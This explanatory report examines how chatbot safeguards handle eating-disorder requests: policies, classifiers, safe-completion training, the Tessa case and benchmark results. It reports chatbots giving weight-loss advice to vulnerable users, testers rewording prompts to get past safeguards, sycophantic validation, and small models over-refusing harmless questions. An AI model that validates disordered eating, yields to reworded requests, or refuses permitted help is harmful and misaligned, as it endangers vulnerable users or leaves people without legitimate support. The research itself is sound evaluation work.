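Instagram's 2012 search ban blocked words on a list, so users could get around it by adding a letter. That usually doesn't work on a chatbot, because its refusal depends on what the whole request appears to mean. This is a big improvement, but the right reply can also depend on who is asking and why, which the model often has to guess. Because the conversation is private, hardly anyone else can tell when the guess is wrong.

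### From a written policy to a reply

By the time someone asks a chatbot about dieting, the developer has already done most of the work that determines the answer.

A model's developer starts by writing rules. Usage policies list what customers may not do with the product, while other documents, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), describe how the model itself should behave. The spec ranks instructions from highest to lowest authority: fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation, rules that OpenAI can vary (for instance, by the user's age), instructions from companies that build products on the model, instructions from users, and defaults that the context can change. A company that builds a fitness coach on an OpenAI model can therefore tell it to discuss only exercise, but can't override a safety rule from the top two levels.

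Next, the developer trains the model to follow the rules. It can show the model examples of good replies and score the model's own attempts so that replies like the best ones become more likely. The rules may include principles as well as specific prohibitions. In its *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Anthropic says it trained them towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. Training changes how likely different replies are, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will apply a rule every time. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products don't yet fully follow its spec.

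When a user sends a message, the product usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved how its model handled harmful requests. The same model may therefore respond less carefully in an app without those instructions.

Some products also use safety classifiers, which are separate models that label prompts or outputs as allowed or disallowed. A classifier can check the user's message before the main model answers, the reply before the user sees it, or both. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one that takes a written policy along with the text and returns a label and its reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* points out that a company can change the policy without retraining the classifier, because the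 policy is part of the input. OpenAI recommends this approach for subtle or fast-changing harms when label quality matters more than speed, so a busy chatbot may need something faster.

It is hard to know which classifiers, if any, check an ordinary question about dieting, and developers give more detail about other dangers. The additional safeguards Anthropic describes for Claude Fable 5.1 mainly block tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions using real-time classifiers to detect child sexual abuse material. For most questions about food, the model's own training probably matters more than any filter around it.

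Finally, a model's answer may depend on the user's likely age, which Instagram's original hashtag ban did not take into account. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists body image and disordered eating among the subjects on which ChatGPT should take extra care with users aged 13 to 17. At the time, OpenAI was starting to use software that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. When the age prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage settings and lets adults prove that they are older.

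### What the rules cover

The main developers all forbid help with eating disorders, though in different words. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services to promote or facilitate disordered eating. For minors, they also prohibit promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise and shaming anyone's body type. An adult can therefore ask for a weight-loss plan that doesn't amount to disordered eating, but a teenager's request has to meet a stricter standard. The policies don't define "unhealthy", so that standard has to be set in the model's training.

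Anthropic once treated disordered eating as a form of self-harm and told users not to facilitate or conceal it. Its *Usage Policy* now has a separate rule against promoting or facilitating eating disorders, which also covers requests for methods. Another rule prohibits content that idealises a body weight or shape in a harmful way, including by treating weight as a measure of a person's worth or discipline. This covers much of the wellness language that platforms have struggled to moderate. A business that uses Anthropic's models to give medical advice, including treatment for a mental health condition such as anorexia, must have a qualified person review the advice. General education about nutrition is exempt, so a recipe app would not need a clinician.

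Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* still put eating disorders under self-harm and say Gemini should not give instructions for either. Meta's *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders* covers what people share on its platforms. It forbids promotion but allows people to discuss their experiences and seek support. That is a reasonable rule for posts, but it doesn't settle how a chatbot should answer someone in private.

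Whether a company classifies eating disorders as self-harm affects what it tests. *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) describes an early industry safety benchmark whose eating-disorder category covered content that encouraged intentional self-harm but left out dieting advice and negative body image, both known risk factors for eating disorders. A model could have passed that test and still given a vulnerable person a lot of unhelpful advice about losing weight.

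Few laws deal specifically with chatbots and eating disorders. Britain's Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it, covers chatbots that search the web or let users share replies with each other, and requires those services to protect children from pro-ED content. It largely left out other chatbots. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require riskier chatbot services to keep children away from several kinds of material, including material that encourages eating disorders. The European Union's AI Act has no specific rule about eating disorders, but it requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines and bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. In the United States, JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts 16 states that had passed chatbot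 laws by the end of July. Most of this legislation is meant to prevent harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten of the enacted bills have provisions for minors. Whether a duty to prevent self-harm also covers eating disorders depends on how each state defines self-harm.

### Safe completions

Developers used to train models mainly to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with this approach using two requests to o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Both asked for the same technical details about setting off a firework material from a distance. The model answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, so the outcome depended on wording, as it did with misspelled hashtags.

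Researchers at OpenAI proposed training the model to consider whether its reply would be safe, rather than focusing on whether the user seemed to mean harm. A safe completion gives as much help as safety permits, instead of a flat refusal. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5.

In the first of two training stages, the researchers give a model a request and the relevant policy, and record its reasoning and answer. Another model discards unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the policy from the remaining examples and train on those, so that the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it. The examples cover three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else.

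In the second stage, the model answers many requests, and two scoring models rate each reply from 0 to 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Because the scores are multiplied, a seriously unsafe reply gets a reward of 0, however useful the person might find it. Suppose someone asks for a diet that the policy forbids. A detailed plan might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains the danger and offers to help plan regular meals might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, because the helpfulness score includes support for the person's underlying well-being even if the reply doesn't do what they asked. Under a system that rewarded correct refusals, the bare refusal would have scored well.

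Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse unsafe requests and the other to give safe completions. Human reviewers compared their replies to 2,000 real requests about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless or ambiguous. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained model, and the safe-completion model gave a third fewer clearly unsafe replies. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent, with the rest tied. On openly malicious requests about illicit activity, OpenAI's automated graders found slightly more unsafe replies from the safe-completion model, although the researchers think these were mostly less serious.

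These are good results, but the research didn't test the method on eating disorders. Its main evaluation covered illicit activity, erotic content, hate speech and private information. The method may also transfer imperfectly, because it often makes an answer safer by making it more general. An overview of how explosives work is much less dangerous than instructions for making them, but health advice that suits most people could encourage someone who already eats too little to keep doing so. Generalised health advice is one of seven categories of risk that Winecoff and Klyman drew from interviews with 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about generative AI.

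The scoring could account for this if the policy specified it and the scoring models could recognise such cases. Some researchers would also prefer to keep a clear line between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal for unsafe requests but steers its wording towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### A teenager asks for a meal plan

Suppose a 15-year-old swimmer tells a chatbot that training leaves her hungry, and asks for a week of dinners that she can cook herself.

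A word list would not block this request. If she added that her sister was recovering from anorexia and would be eating the same meals, a list containing "anorexia" would block it. A girl who wanted a meal plan to help her eat less could get one by asking only for "a week of healthy dinners". The list would make both mistakes because it matches words regardless of what the request is for.

A classifier that considered the whole message should have no trouble with the sister's recovery. Its other decisions would depend on the policy. If the policy disallowed diet plans for minors, the classifier might block the swimmer's dinners, and if it required an explicit sign of disordered eating, the other girl's request would pass. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) warns that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can leave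 gaps or lead to overly broad filtering. To help with this, the company released six policies for its classifier, including one on harmful body ideals and behaviours. Even with a good policy, a classifier that checks one message at a time could miss a worrying pattern in a long conversation, and it can't ask the girl what she means.

The trained model can reply with a question, use what the girl said earlier, suggest enough food for someone who trains hard, and leave out weight loss. But it could still refuse because her request resembles ones it was trained to refuse. It could also offer a diet that an adult might want, especially if she hadn't given her age and the software had classified her as an adult. And since chatbots produce their replies partly at random, it might handle the same request well one time and badly another.

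The hardest case is when both girls send the same message, because no system can tell them apart from the message alone. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a similar difficulty in conversations about suicide and self-harm, where people's intentions are often ambiguous and the right response isn't always clear. A follow-up question may help, but someone hiding an illness can give a misleading answer.

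The idea behind safe completions is useful here because the model doesn't have to work out which girl it is talking to. It can look for a reply that would be reasonable for either, such as a week of filling dinners with no targets and no praise for eating less. This won't always be possible, because a patient and a healthy athlete sometimes need quite different advice. A reply that is harmless to both may also not help either very much.

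### Ban and refusal compared

| | Hashtag ban | Model's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A particular string of letters | The apparent meaning of the request, in context |
| What it withholds | Search results, while the posts stay up | New text or images |
| Whom it affects | Everyone who searches for the tag, including a public group | One person in a private conversation |
| How users can adapt | Choose another tag that others recognise | Describe the request differently |
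| How fast the company can respond | At once, if it knows the new word | Quickly for instructions and some classifiers, more slowly for training |
| Whether workarounds spread | Yes, through public posts and search suggestions | Not through the chatbot, but people can share them elsewhere |
| What outsiders can observe | Blocked searches and surviving public posts | Replies to their own test requests |

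The first difference favours the model. A language model would easily recognise many of the respellings in the Instagram data, and it can tell a recovery post from one that encourages an eating disorder more often than a word list can. Winecoff and Klyman cite the Instagram bans as a warning that rigid safeguards fail when users adapt. A guardrail that responds to meaning avoids much of this problem, though it still has to deal with requests that sound harmless.

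Unlike a search ban, a successful refusal leaves no harmful text behind. But the model can still produce that text in response to a later request. The result may be worse than an old post, because the model can tailor it to the person and answer questions about it. Winecoff and Klyman also note that people tend to find generative AI more authoritative or engaging than other digital sources, and may examine its replies less critically. A refusal also doesn't remove existing posts from the web, where the person could still look for them.

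### Adapting and updating

A new spelling of a tag on Instagram was useful only if other people used it too. Chatbot users can't see what others type, so a workaround doesn't spread from one conversation to the next. This helps the model less than it might seem, because users don't need to coordinate with anyone and can ask for the same thing in many ways. Someone may describe a dangerous diet in harmless-sounding terms without knowing that a guardrail exists. A workaround discussed on a forum may also work for everyone who uses the same model.

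Developers can respond faster than platforms could in some respects. Instagram could add a word to its ban list in moments, but someone had to notice the word first, and new ones kept appearing. One change to a classifier's policy can cover many ways of expressing the same idea, and it applies to every conversation the classifier checks. A developer can also edit the system prompt. Changing what the model learned in training takes longer and may affect its replies on other subjects. Developers also can't update copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, once other people are running them.

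A fast update can also introduce a new mistake everywhere at once. OpenAI includes test cases in its Teen Safety Policy Pack and tells companies to run them before releasing any change to a classifier's policy. Tessa, a chatbot that NEDA offered to people with eating disorders, shows why. Tessa originally gave only prewritten replies. According to Winecoff and Klyman, the company that supplied the technology replaced these with a generative model without NEDA's knowledge, and Tessa began giving weight-loss advice. NEDA shut it down in 2023 after users complained on social media.

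### One person in private

A refusal is less disruptive than a community ban because it doesn't separate people from their friends or delete their diaries. This matters a lot, given what people told Feuston and colleagues about losing their accounts. But developers can close accounts too. Anthropic may warn, limit or suspend users who appear to have broken its rules, although it says a blocked reply doesn't by itself mean someone has broken them. Someone whose account is closed could lose months of private conversations, much as Instagram users lost their diaries.

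Privacy also removes some protection. Friends or relatives might see a public post and get the person help, as LiveJournal argued in 2007, but they won't come across a private chat that way. OpenAI has introduced parental controls and has discussed parental notifications with its expert advisers. These measures may help some teenagers, but others have good reasons to keep a parent out of the conversation, and an adult living alone may have nobody to notify.

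The biggest disadvantage for researchers is the loss of public evidence. The Instagram researchers could still study the posts that remained public. With a chatbot, they couldn't see what a person asked after a refusal or whether the person came back. The developer can see some of this. Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 anonymised ChatGPT requests in their main evaluation, which independent researchers couldn't have done without OpenAI's help. The Virginia commission complains that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting.

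Outsiders can test a chatbot by sending it the same request a hundred times, changing only the stated age or another single detail, and comparing the replies. These experiments can show fairly directly what a guardrail catches and misses, if the test requests resemble what people with eating disorders actually write. Outsiders couldn't study Instagram's 2012 hashtag ban this way, because no one could rerun it with different tags.

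## Do model safeguards catch risk that is not spelled out?

Current models seem to handle most openly dangerous requests about eating disorders well, and these are mostly what developers test. There is much less evidence that models can detect when an ordinary request comes from someone who is ill. The best-known failure to do this came from Tessa, the chatbot that NEDA shut down in 2023.

### Tessa and its script

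Tessa began as careful clinical research. Psychologists rewrote an existing prevention course, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, as eight text conversations about subjects such as media images, exercise and critical comments. The course was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 women at high risk either to use the chatbot, Tessa, or to join a waiting list. Six months later, concerns about weight and shape had fallen more among Tessa's users than among the women on the waiting list, a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The groups didn't differ in how much their depression, anxiety or belief in the thin ideal had changed. But the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the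 Tessa group, though this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.26 to 3.59. If 80 percent of the women on the waiting list had stayed free of an eating disorder, a ratio of 2.13 would mean that about 90 percent of Tessa's users did.

Tessa's script still made mistakes. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports the team's review of 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. The designers had wanted Tessa to be encouraging, so it praised almost any answer. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another said they had felt best about their body when they were underweight, and Tessa congratulated them on remembering a time when they felt confident.

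The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and used software that classified comments as positive or negative to choose between prewritten replies. It had made many of these changes by March 2020, and it found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments (about half of the total) it reviewed from then on. The whole review took no more than 60 hours over six months, which was possible because Tessa had a limited number of replies to fix.

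Tessa's reply about "great qualities" seems to have come from a fixed script, although *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites it as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based. The script praised the user because it took no account of what they had written, and the designers brought in the software to correct this.

### The upgrade

In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a generative AI feature to answer users' questions. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about it and she would not have approved it.

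In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled for years with an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its answer included resources on healthy eating, and when she asked for more detail, it gave her weight-loss advice with numerical targets. A commercial diet programme had told her much the same when she was 10. She said the advice might sound "benign to the general listener", but that a focus on losing weight fuels an eating disorder. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and it took Tessa down less than a day later.

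A filter for dangerous content would probably have let this advice through, since many doctors and diet programmes give similar advice. Yet there were obvious signs that Maxwell might be at risk. She was using an eating-disorder charity's service, and her first message mentioned eating disorders. Cass had added a general question-answering feature to a service where general answers were unsafe.

The script may not have been safe either. In October 2022, another specialist had complained that Tessa was dividing snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones. Cass said these words came from prewritten text, while Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written them. The designers had not meant the course for people who were already ill, but some users probably were, because NEDA had promoted Tessa while closing its helpline. Maxwell was testing Tessa, and as far as we know, nobody has published how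 many people with eating disorders received similar advice.

### Seven kinds of risk

Maxwell and Fitzsimmons-Craft were both among the 15 experts whose interviews gave Winecoff and Klyman their seven categories of risk:

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Generalised health advice | Giving a standard diet plan to someone who already eats too little |
| Encouraging disordered behaviour | Recommending a dangerous way to lose weight |
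| Helping to conceal symptoms | Advising someone on hiding their illness from their family |
| Creating thinspiration | Producing pictures of idealised bodies |
| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs | Agreeing with someone's harsh view of themselves, or rating their looks |
| Excessive focus on the body | Suggesting exercises to change one part of the body |
| Narrow views of eating disorders | Describing every patient as a thin, young, white woman |

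A model can often recognise encouragement and concealment from the words of a request. Harmful generalised advice is harder to recognise because the harm depends on who receives it. Brittany Matheson, a clinical psychologist at Stanford, pointed out that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest available choice for someone with anorexia. Fitzsimmons-Craft said a chatbot's answer might agree with official guidelines and still be "just wrong for this population."

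Clinicians can use a patient's tone, history and body language to judge why the patient is asking a question, while a chatbot has less information. Clinicians also don't always answer the question. If a patient demands to know why they need to eat a certain amount, a clinician might ask what nourishing themselves means to them, said Savannah Erwin, a psychologist. A chatbot could ask the same thing, but it would first need some sign that the question was about more than nutrition.

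The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm. If it never does, a developer could solve much of the problem by training its model not to give any. But many people ask for such advice because a doctor has told them to lose weight, and refusing them all would be a major drawback.

Winecoff and Klyman recruited their 15 experts through personal contacts and referrals, and some knew little about AI. The study's categories are a well-informed list of what could go wrong, but the interviews couldn't show how often any of it happens.

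The list is still useful for judging safety tests. The first AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group, left out dieting advice and negative body image, and so omitted most of the first category and much of the fifth. Many other tests count eating disorders as a kind of self-harm and report a single score for both. If 50 of a test's 1,000 self-harm prompts concern eating disorders, a model could fail all 50 and still score 95 percent.

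Automated grading is another weakness. Developers often use one model to grade another's replies because people can't read them all. Winecoff and Klyman cite research in which automated tools often misread the sentiment of thinspiration when compared with experts' readings. A grading model that rates ordinary diet advice as safe will pass a chatbot that gives it to anyone, including people with eating disorders.

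### What the 41 percent figure measured

The most widely quoted test comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that wants stricter regulation of AI. In June 2023 its researchers sent 20 prompts to each of three chatbots (ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI), then repeated them with wording meant to defeat the safeguards. They also sent 20 other prompts to each of three image generators.

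| Test | Replies | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, plain prompts | 60 | 23% |
| Chatbots, prompts meant to defeat safeguards | 60 | 67% |
| Image generators | 60 | 32% |
| Total | 180 | 41% |

The Center led with the total of 41 percent, which combines three different tests. The figure was 23 percent for chatbots when testers weren't trying to bypass the safeguards. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025) later reported that 32 to 41 percent of "bot responses" were harmful, but the 32 percent figure covers only images, and the 41 percent figure includes attempts to bypass the safeguards.

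The Center wrote its prompts to find failures, drawing on research and posts from eating-disorder forums, and most of the prompts openly asked for something dangerous. Even the 23 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of what ordinary users saw. The Center published the prompts, which is helpful, but it did not publish a definition of "harmful" or any measure of whether its raters agreed.

With plain prompts, Bard gave ten harmful answers, ChatGPT gave four and My AI gave none. So models could be trained to refuse these requests in 2023, and some companies hadn't trained theirs well enough to do it. The Center didn't send any harmless requests, so we can't tell whether My AI also refused questions it should have answered.

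Ninety-four percent of the chatbots' harmful replies included a warning that the content might be dangerous and advice to see a professional. The models evidently associated the requests with danger but still answered them, and a warning does little good when the instructions come with it.

In August 2025 the Center published *Fake Friend*, a study of ChatGPT in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds. It classed more than half of 1,200 replies as harmful. The prompts also covered self-harm and drugs, so this isn't a rate for eating disorders alone, and the Center had again chosen prompts it expected to produce harmful replies. But the result suggests that ChatGPT's protection of teenagers was still unreliable two years after the first study. OpenAI has since released several new models and added special settings for teenagers, so neither study shows how ChatGPT behaves now.

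### Naming the illness

To find out whether a model takes account of who is asking, researchers need to change the person and the request separately. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, did this with 11,712 prompts. Each prompt had two parts:

prompt = context + request

The context was either an ordinary goal, such as eating well, or something that should make a model more careful, namely a mention of an eating disorder or a misleading reason for asking. The request was either ordinary, such as a question about a single food, or risky, such as a demand for a severely restrictive meal plan.

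The researchers tested three small open-weight models and used software to count how often each one refused completely:

| Context and request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary context, ordinary request | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ordinary context, risky request | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Risky context, ordinary request | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Risky context, risky request | 70% | 83% | 97% |

Context affected the models' responses far more than the request itself did. The models nearly always provided a dangerously restrictive plan when somebody with an ordinary goal asked for one, but they often refused even ordinary requests in a risky context, such as whether a person with anorexia could eat butter.

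These models worked much like a keyword filter. They responded to the name of an illness but missed a risky request when it didn't include one. They also gave weaker protection when a prompt used a less familiar name for an eating disorder. Many people with eating disorders don't think of themselves as ill, or don't want to say so, and a model like this would protect them least.

An eating-disorder clinician who co-wrote the paper rated 268 of the replies. For risky requests in an ordinary context, the clinician judged 71 percent of each model's replies unsafe. With only 21 such replies per model, each model's true rate could plausibly be between 50 and 86 percent. Even when both the request and the context were ordinary, the clinician judged about 30 percent of the advice from Gemma and Llama unsafe, compared with 4 percent for Qwen. Much of the language in replies to ordinary prompts came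 from diet culture, including labels of foods as good or bad and tips on feeling full.

Only one person did the rating, so we don't know whether other clinicians would have agreed. The paper's overall figure of 44.7 percent safe is also hard to reconcile with its breakdown by model, which adds up to more than half. The breakdown is more useful anyway, because the researchers deliberately filled the sample with risky prompts.

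The clinician judged every complete refusal safe. That is a narrow standard, since a safe reply can still be useless. Someone with anorexia who asks whether they can eat butter may well take a refusal to answer as a no. Pucci and colleagues report that the clinicians they consulted thought refusing was not enough and wanted replies to balance safety with empathy.

All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the ones behind today's main chatbots. The results illustrate how a safeguard can depend on a label, but they don't show that the leading models still have this problem.

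### Scores for newer models

For those models, most of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a separate test for disordered eating, according to *Section 8*, an independent summary of part of the card. The model refused 0.01 percent of harmless requests, the lowest rate among the Claude models compared, and handled harmful requests about as well as the others.

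Testing eating disorders separately is an improvement, because good results on suicide can no longer hide bad ones on eating disorders. The model refused one in 10,000 harmless requests, which suggests that over-refusal is no longer much of a problem for it, at least in simple cases. But these results depend on how the developer decides which requests are harmless. If the developer judges by wording alone, a request for a week of light dinners counts as harmless, and a model gets credit for answering it whoever is asking. A model that often helped people with hidden eating disorders to diet could then score almost perfectly.

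Anthropic says one of its tests for suicide and self-harm uses single messages with no earlier conversation. It runs these tests without the system prompt to see how the model behaves by itself. This is a sensible way to compare models, but a model can't use clues about a person that the test leaves out.

Longer tests give the model more context. *Section 8* reports that Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94 percent of extended conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This was the largest gain among ten risk categories. The summary attributes the gain partly to new grading criteria, such as whether the model referred the person to crisis services, so it's hard to know how much came from better behaviour. The summary gives no equivalent figure for eating disorders.

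OpenAI's scores have also risen quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5 released less than two months apart. The share of replies that its graders did not consider unsafe rose from 27 to 93 percent in difficult conversations about mental health, and from 87 to 93 percent in conversations where people expressed an intention to harm themselves. The tests were new and neither was specific to eating disorders, but the results show that a developer can change a model's behaviour a lot in a short time once it measures the problem.

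The low starting point is less alarming because OpenAI builds such tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It began using these harder cases because its older tests no longer revealed much.

Election-related tests in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 show that simple tests can miss differences between models. All six models compared gave harmless replies to at least 99 percent of single harmful requests, and Sonnet 5 and its predecessor both scored 100 percent. In more ambiguous cases, however, Sonnet 5 was better than its predecessor at separating the harmful part of a request from the part it could help with.

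Developers have started to test the harder task of catching risk that is not spelled out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental-health tests in which a simulated user talks to the model and tries to draw out a bad reply. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in serious cases where the risk "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request." OpenAI also reported that Astra applied the rules for users under 18 more consistently and refused fewer harmless requests.

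This is the most direct evidence that models are getting better at recognising unstated risk. But the claim covers many kinds of harm, including fraud and violence, and someone planning an attack may leave quite different clues from someone who is eating too little. Pucci and colleagues' method would work well on current models, and outsiders could apply it without the developers' help.

### Why checking single messages is not enough

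Even a small error rate adds up over a long conversation. If each reply has a probability p of being harmful, and the errors are independent, then the probability of at least one harmful reply in n replies is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of replies are harmful and errors are independent, someone who receives 50 replies has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one harmful reply. Real errors aren't independent, because a model that has misinterpreted a person is likely to do so again. Harmful replies would therefore be concentrated among fewer people, each of whom would get more of them.

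Replies that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. Forty questions in a day about the nutrients in meals may be a symptom of an eating disorder, even though each question is ordinary. Winecoff and Klyman worry that a system that adapts to a user's earlier messages could lead them from innocent questions to harmful advice, much as recommendation systems have done on social media.

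The same history could help the model work out that someone is ill. Suppose 5 percent of the people who ask a chatbot for a diet plan have an eating disorder, so the odds are 1 to 19. Now suppose the person mentions three things, each of which is three times as common among people with an eating disorder as among other dieters. If the clues are independent:

new odds = (1/19) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/19

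The probability has risen from 5 percent to about 59 percent, whereas a single clue would have raised it to only 14 percent. A classifier that checks each message separately can't combine the clues, but the main model can if it still has the earlier messages. If the model assumed that everyone at 59 percent was at risk, it would still be wrong about two people in five. That may be too uncertain to justify a refusal, but it is reason enough to ask how the person is getting on with food.

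Chatbots' tendency to agree with users makes unstated risk harder to catch. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of which replies are better, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. In *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances and his co-author argue that validation helps with some problems but can make an eating disorder worse. They don't give enough evidence for their claim that engagement is the highest priority in chatbot design, but their worry about validation is reasonable. Tessa's designers had encountered a simple version of the problem when their script praised whatever users wrote.

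Agreement can be harmful even when every sentence sounds kind. If someone says they feel guilty about eating dinner, a model might reply that the guilt is understandable and suggest a lighter meal tomorrow. A filter for cruel or dangerous language would not flag this reply, even though the reply reinforces the person's belief that eating dinner was a mistake.

Winecoff and Klyman describe a ten-day study in which people used a chatbot made to help them manage an eating disorder. Participants valued being able to talk without being judged, and they trusted the chatbot highly, but it sometimes supported dieting or drew attention to weight. According to Psychiatric Times, none of the 26 participants questioned its mistakes. The sample is small, but the result is still worrying because developers often rely on users to report bad replies.

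Older thinspiration images mostly showed models and celebrities, whom many people could dismiss as irrelevant to them. An image generator can produce someone of the user's own age, height and ethnicity, which may make the ideal seem more attainable. The user may not need to ask for thinness, because these systems learn from pictures that overrepresent idealised women. The system would then have to judge the picture itself, which Tumblr's moderators struggled to do with far fewer pictures.

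Some people were making such images by 2023. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found a thread of AI-generated thinspiration on an eating-disorder forum with more than 500,000 users. One user looked forward to making personalised pictures once the software could draw better faces, as it now can.

### Understanding slang is not the same as recognising illness

Current language models can probably recognize most of the respellings that got past Instagram's search ban, because they are trained on huge amounts of informal writing, including misspellings, and can often work out an unfamiliar word from the sentence around it.

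Models also had little trouble with slang in the Center's 2023 test. Some prompts used terms from pro-ED communities, and Bard answered one of them with a full diet and exercise plan. It interpreted the term well enough to give a harmful answer, but its safeguards did not block the request based on that meaning.

Safeguards probably still have gaps. A model may not know a term invented after its training, especially one that uses an ordinary word. As far as we know, nobody has published a test of how well the latest models understand pro-ED slang, so we can't say how large the gaps are.

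A model could know every slang term and still be bad at recognising who is vulnerable. A mother who finds a strange word on her daughter's phone might ask a chatbot what it means. She needs a clear answer and advice on what to do next, and the model would be wrong to treat the word as a sign that she is ill. Her daughter might ask for a healthy meal plan without using any slang, because she has no need to show a chatbot that she belongs to a group.

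Developers should therefore test separately whether a model understands slang and whether it recognizes vulnerability. For slang, they can check whether the model explains a term correctly. For vulnerability, they need pairs of conversations that end with the same request but contain different clues about the person, and clinicians to judge whether the model should have replied differently.

### What clinicians reported in 2026

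Clinicians say that some patients are already using chatbots to support their illness. *Parents may not know* (September 2026), from the treatment provider Eating Recovery Center, describes psychologists' warnings about children who use a chatbot as a "secret eating disorder coach". The center's own expert, Kaitlin Slaven, said parents may have no idea. In the press release *AI tools are reinforcing eating disorder behaviours in vulnerable women*, Castle Craig, another treatment provider, calls for urgent clinical oversight of AI platforms.

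A clinician interviewed by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, described people who upload photographs of themselves to ChatGPT and ask whether they look all right. Sometimes it reassures them, and sometimes it confirms their worst fear and lists things to fix, which can deepen their preoccupation with their looks. The clinician avoids this with patients and friends by telling them, "I'm not going to comment on your appearance." A chatbot could do the same, but most people who ask about a photograph want help choosing a jacket or a profile picture, and refusing would annoy them without helping them.

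These reports fit the risks that Winecoff and Klyman's experts described, and they come from people who talk to patients. But they don't include counts, and they rarely identify the model or quote the conversation, so we can't tell whether a safeguard failed or the patient was using a product without one. Some users, for example, have built chatbot characters to encourage eating disorders. Eating Recovery Center and Castle Craig also sell treatment and benefit from publicity about the danger. And clinicians mainly see people ill enough to need them, so they are less likely to hear from someone whom a chatbot turned away or persuaded to get help early.

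## What do refusals do to the people refused, and where do they go next?

Most current models rarely refuse harmless questions about health. When they do refuse, people find it frustrating and sometimes shaming, and someone who came for support may be left without it at a bad moment. Some then try another chatbot. As far as we know, nobody has measured how many people do this, and no study has followed people with eating disorders after a model refused them.

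### How often do models refuse harmless questions?

Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that was safe to answer. Researchers measure it by sending a model requests that they have judged safe:

over-refusal rate = safe requests refused / safe requests sent

Measuring refusals also requires a way to recognise them. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), a test of how well models follow Australian mental-health ethics, searches each reply for typical refusal phrases and also has a second model judge it. The phrase search is easy to run, but it can mistake a reply that opens with an apology and then answers the question for a refusal. It often flagged more replies from models specialised in medicine or mental health than from general models, and models with more flagged replies often gave less ethical answers. Frequent refusals are therefore not a sign that a model handles sensitive questions well.

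Recent refusal rates for mental-health questions are low. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations from a widely used OpenAI health test. Claude Opus 5 refused ten of them (1.6 percent), Claude Fable 5 refused three (0.5 percent), and the other 18 models refused none. Opus 5's refusals were mostly to questions about psychiatric medication and requests from people writing as clinicians. The count covers only empty replies that the provider's system marked as refusals, so it may miss replies that politely declined to help.

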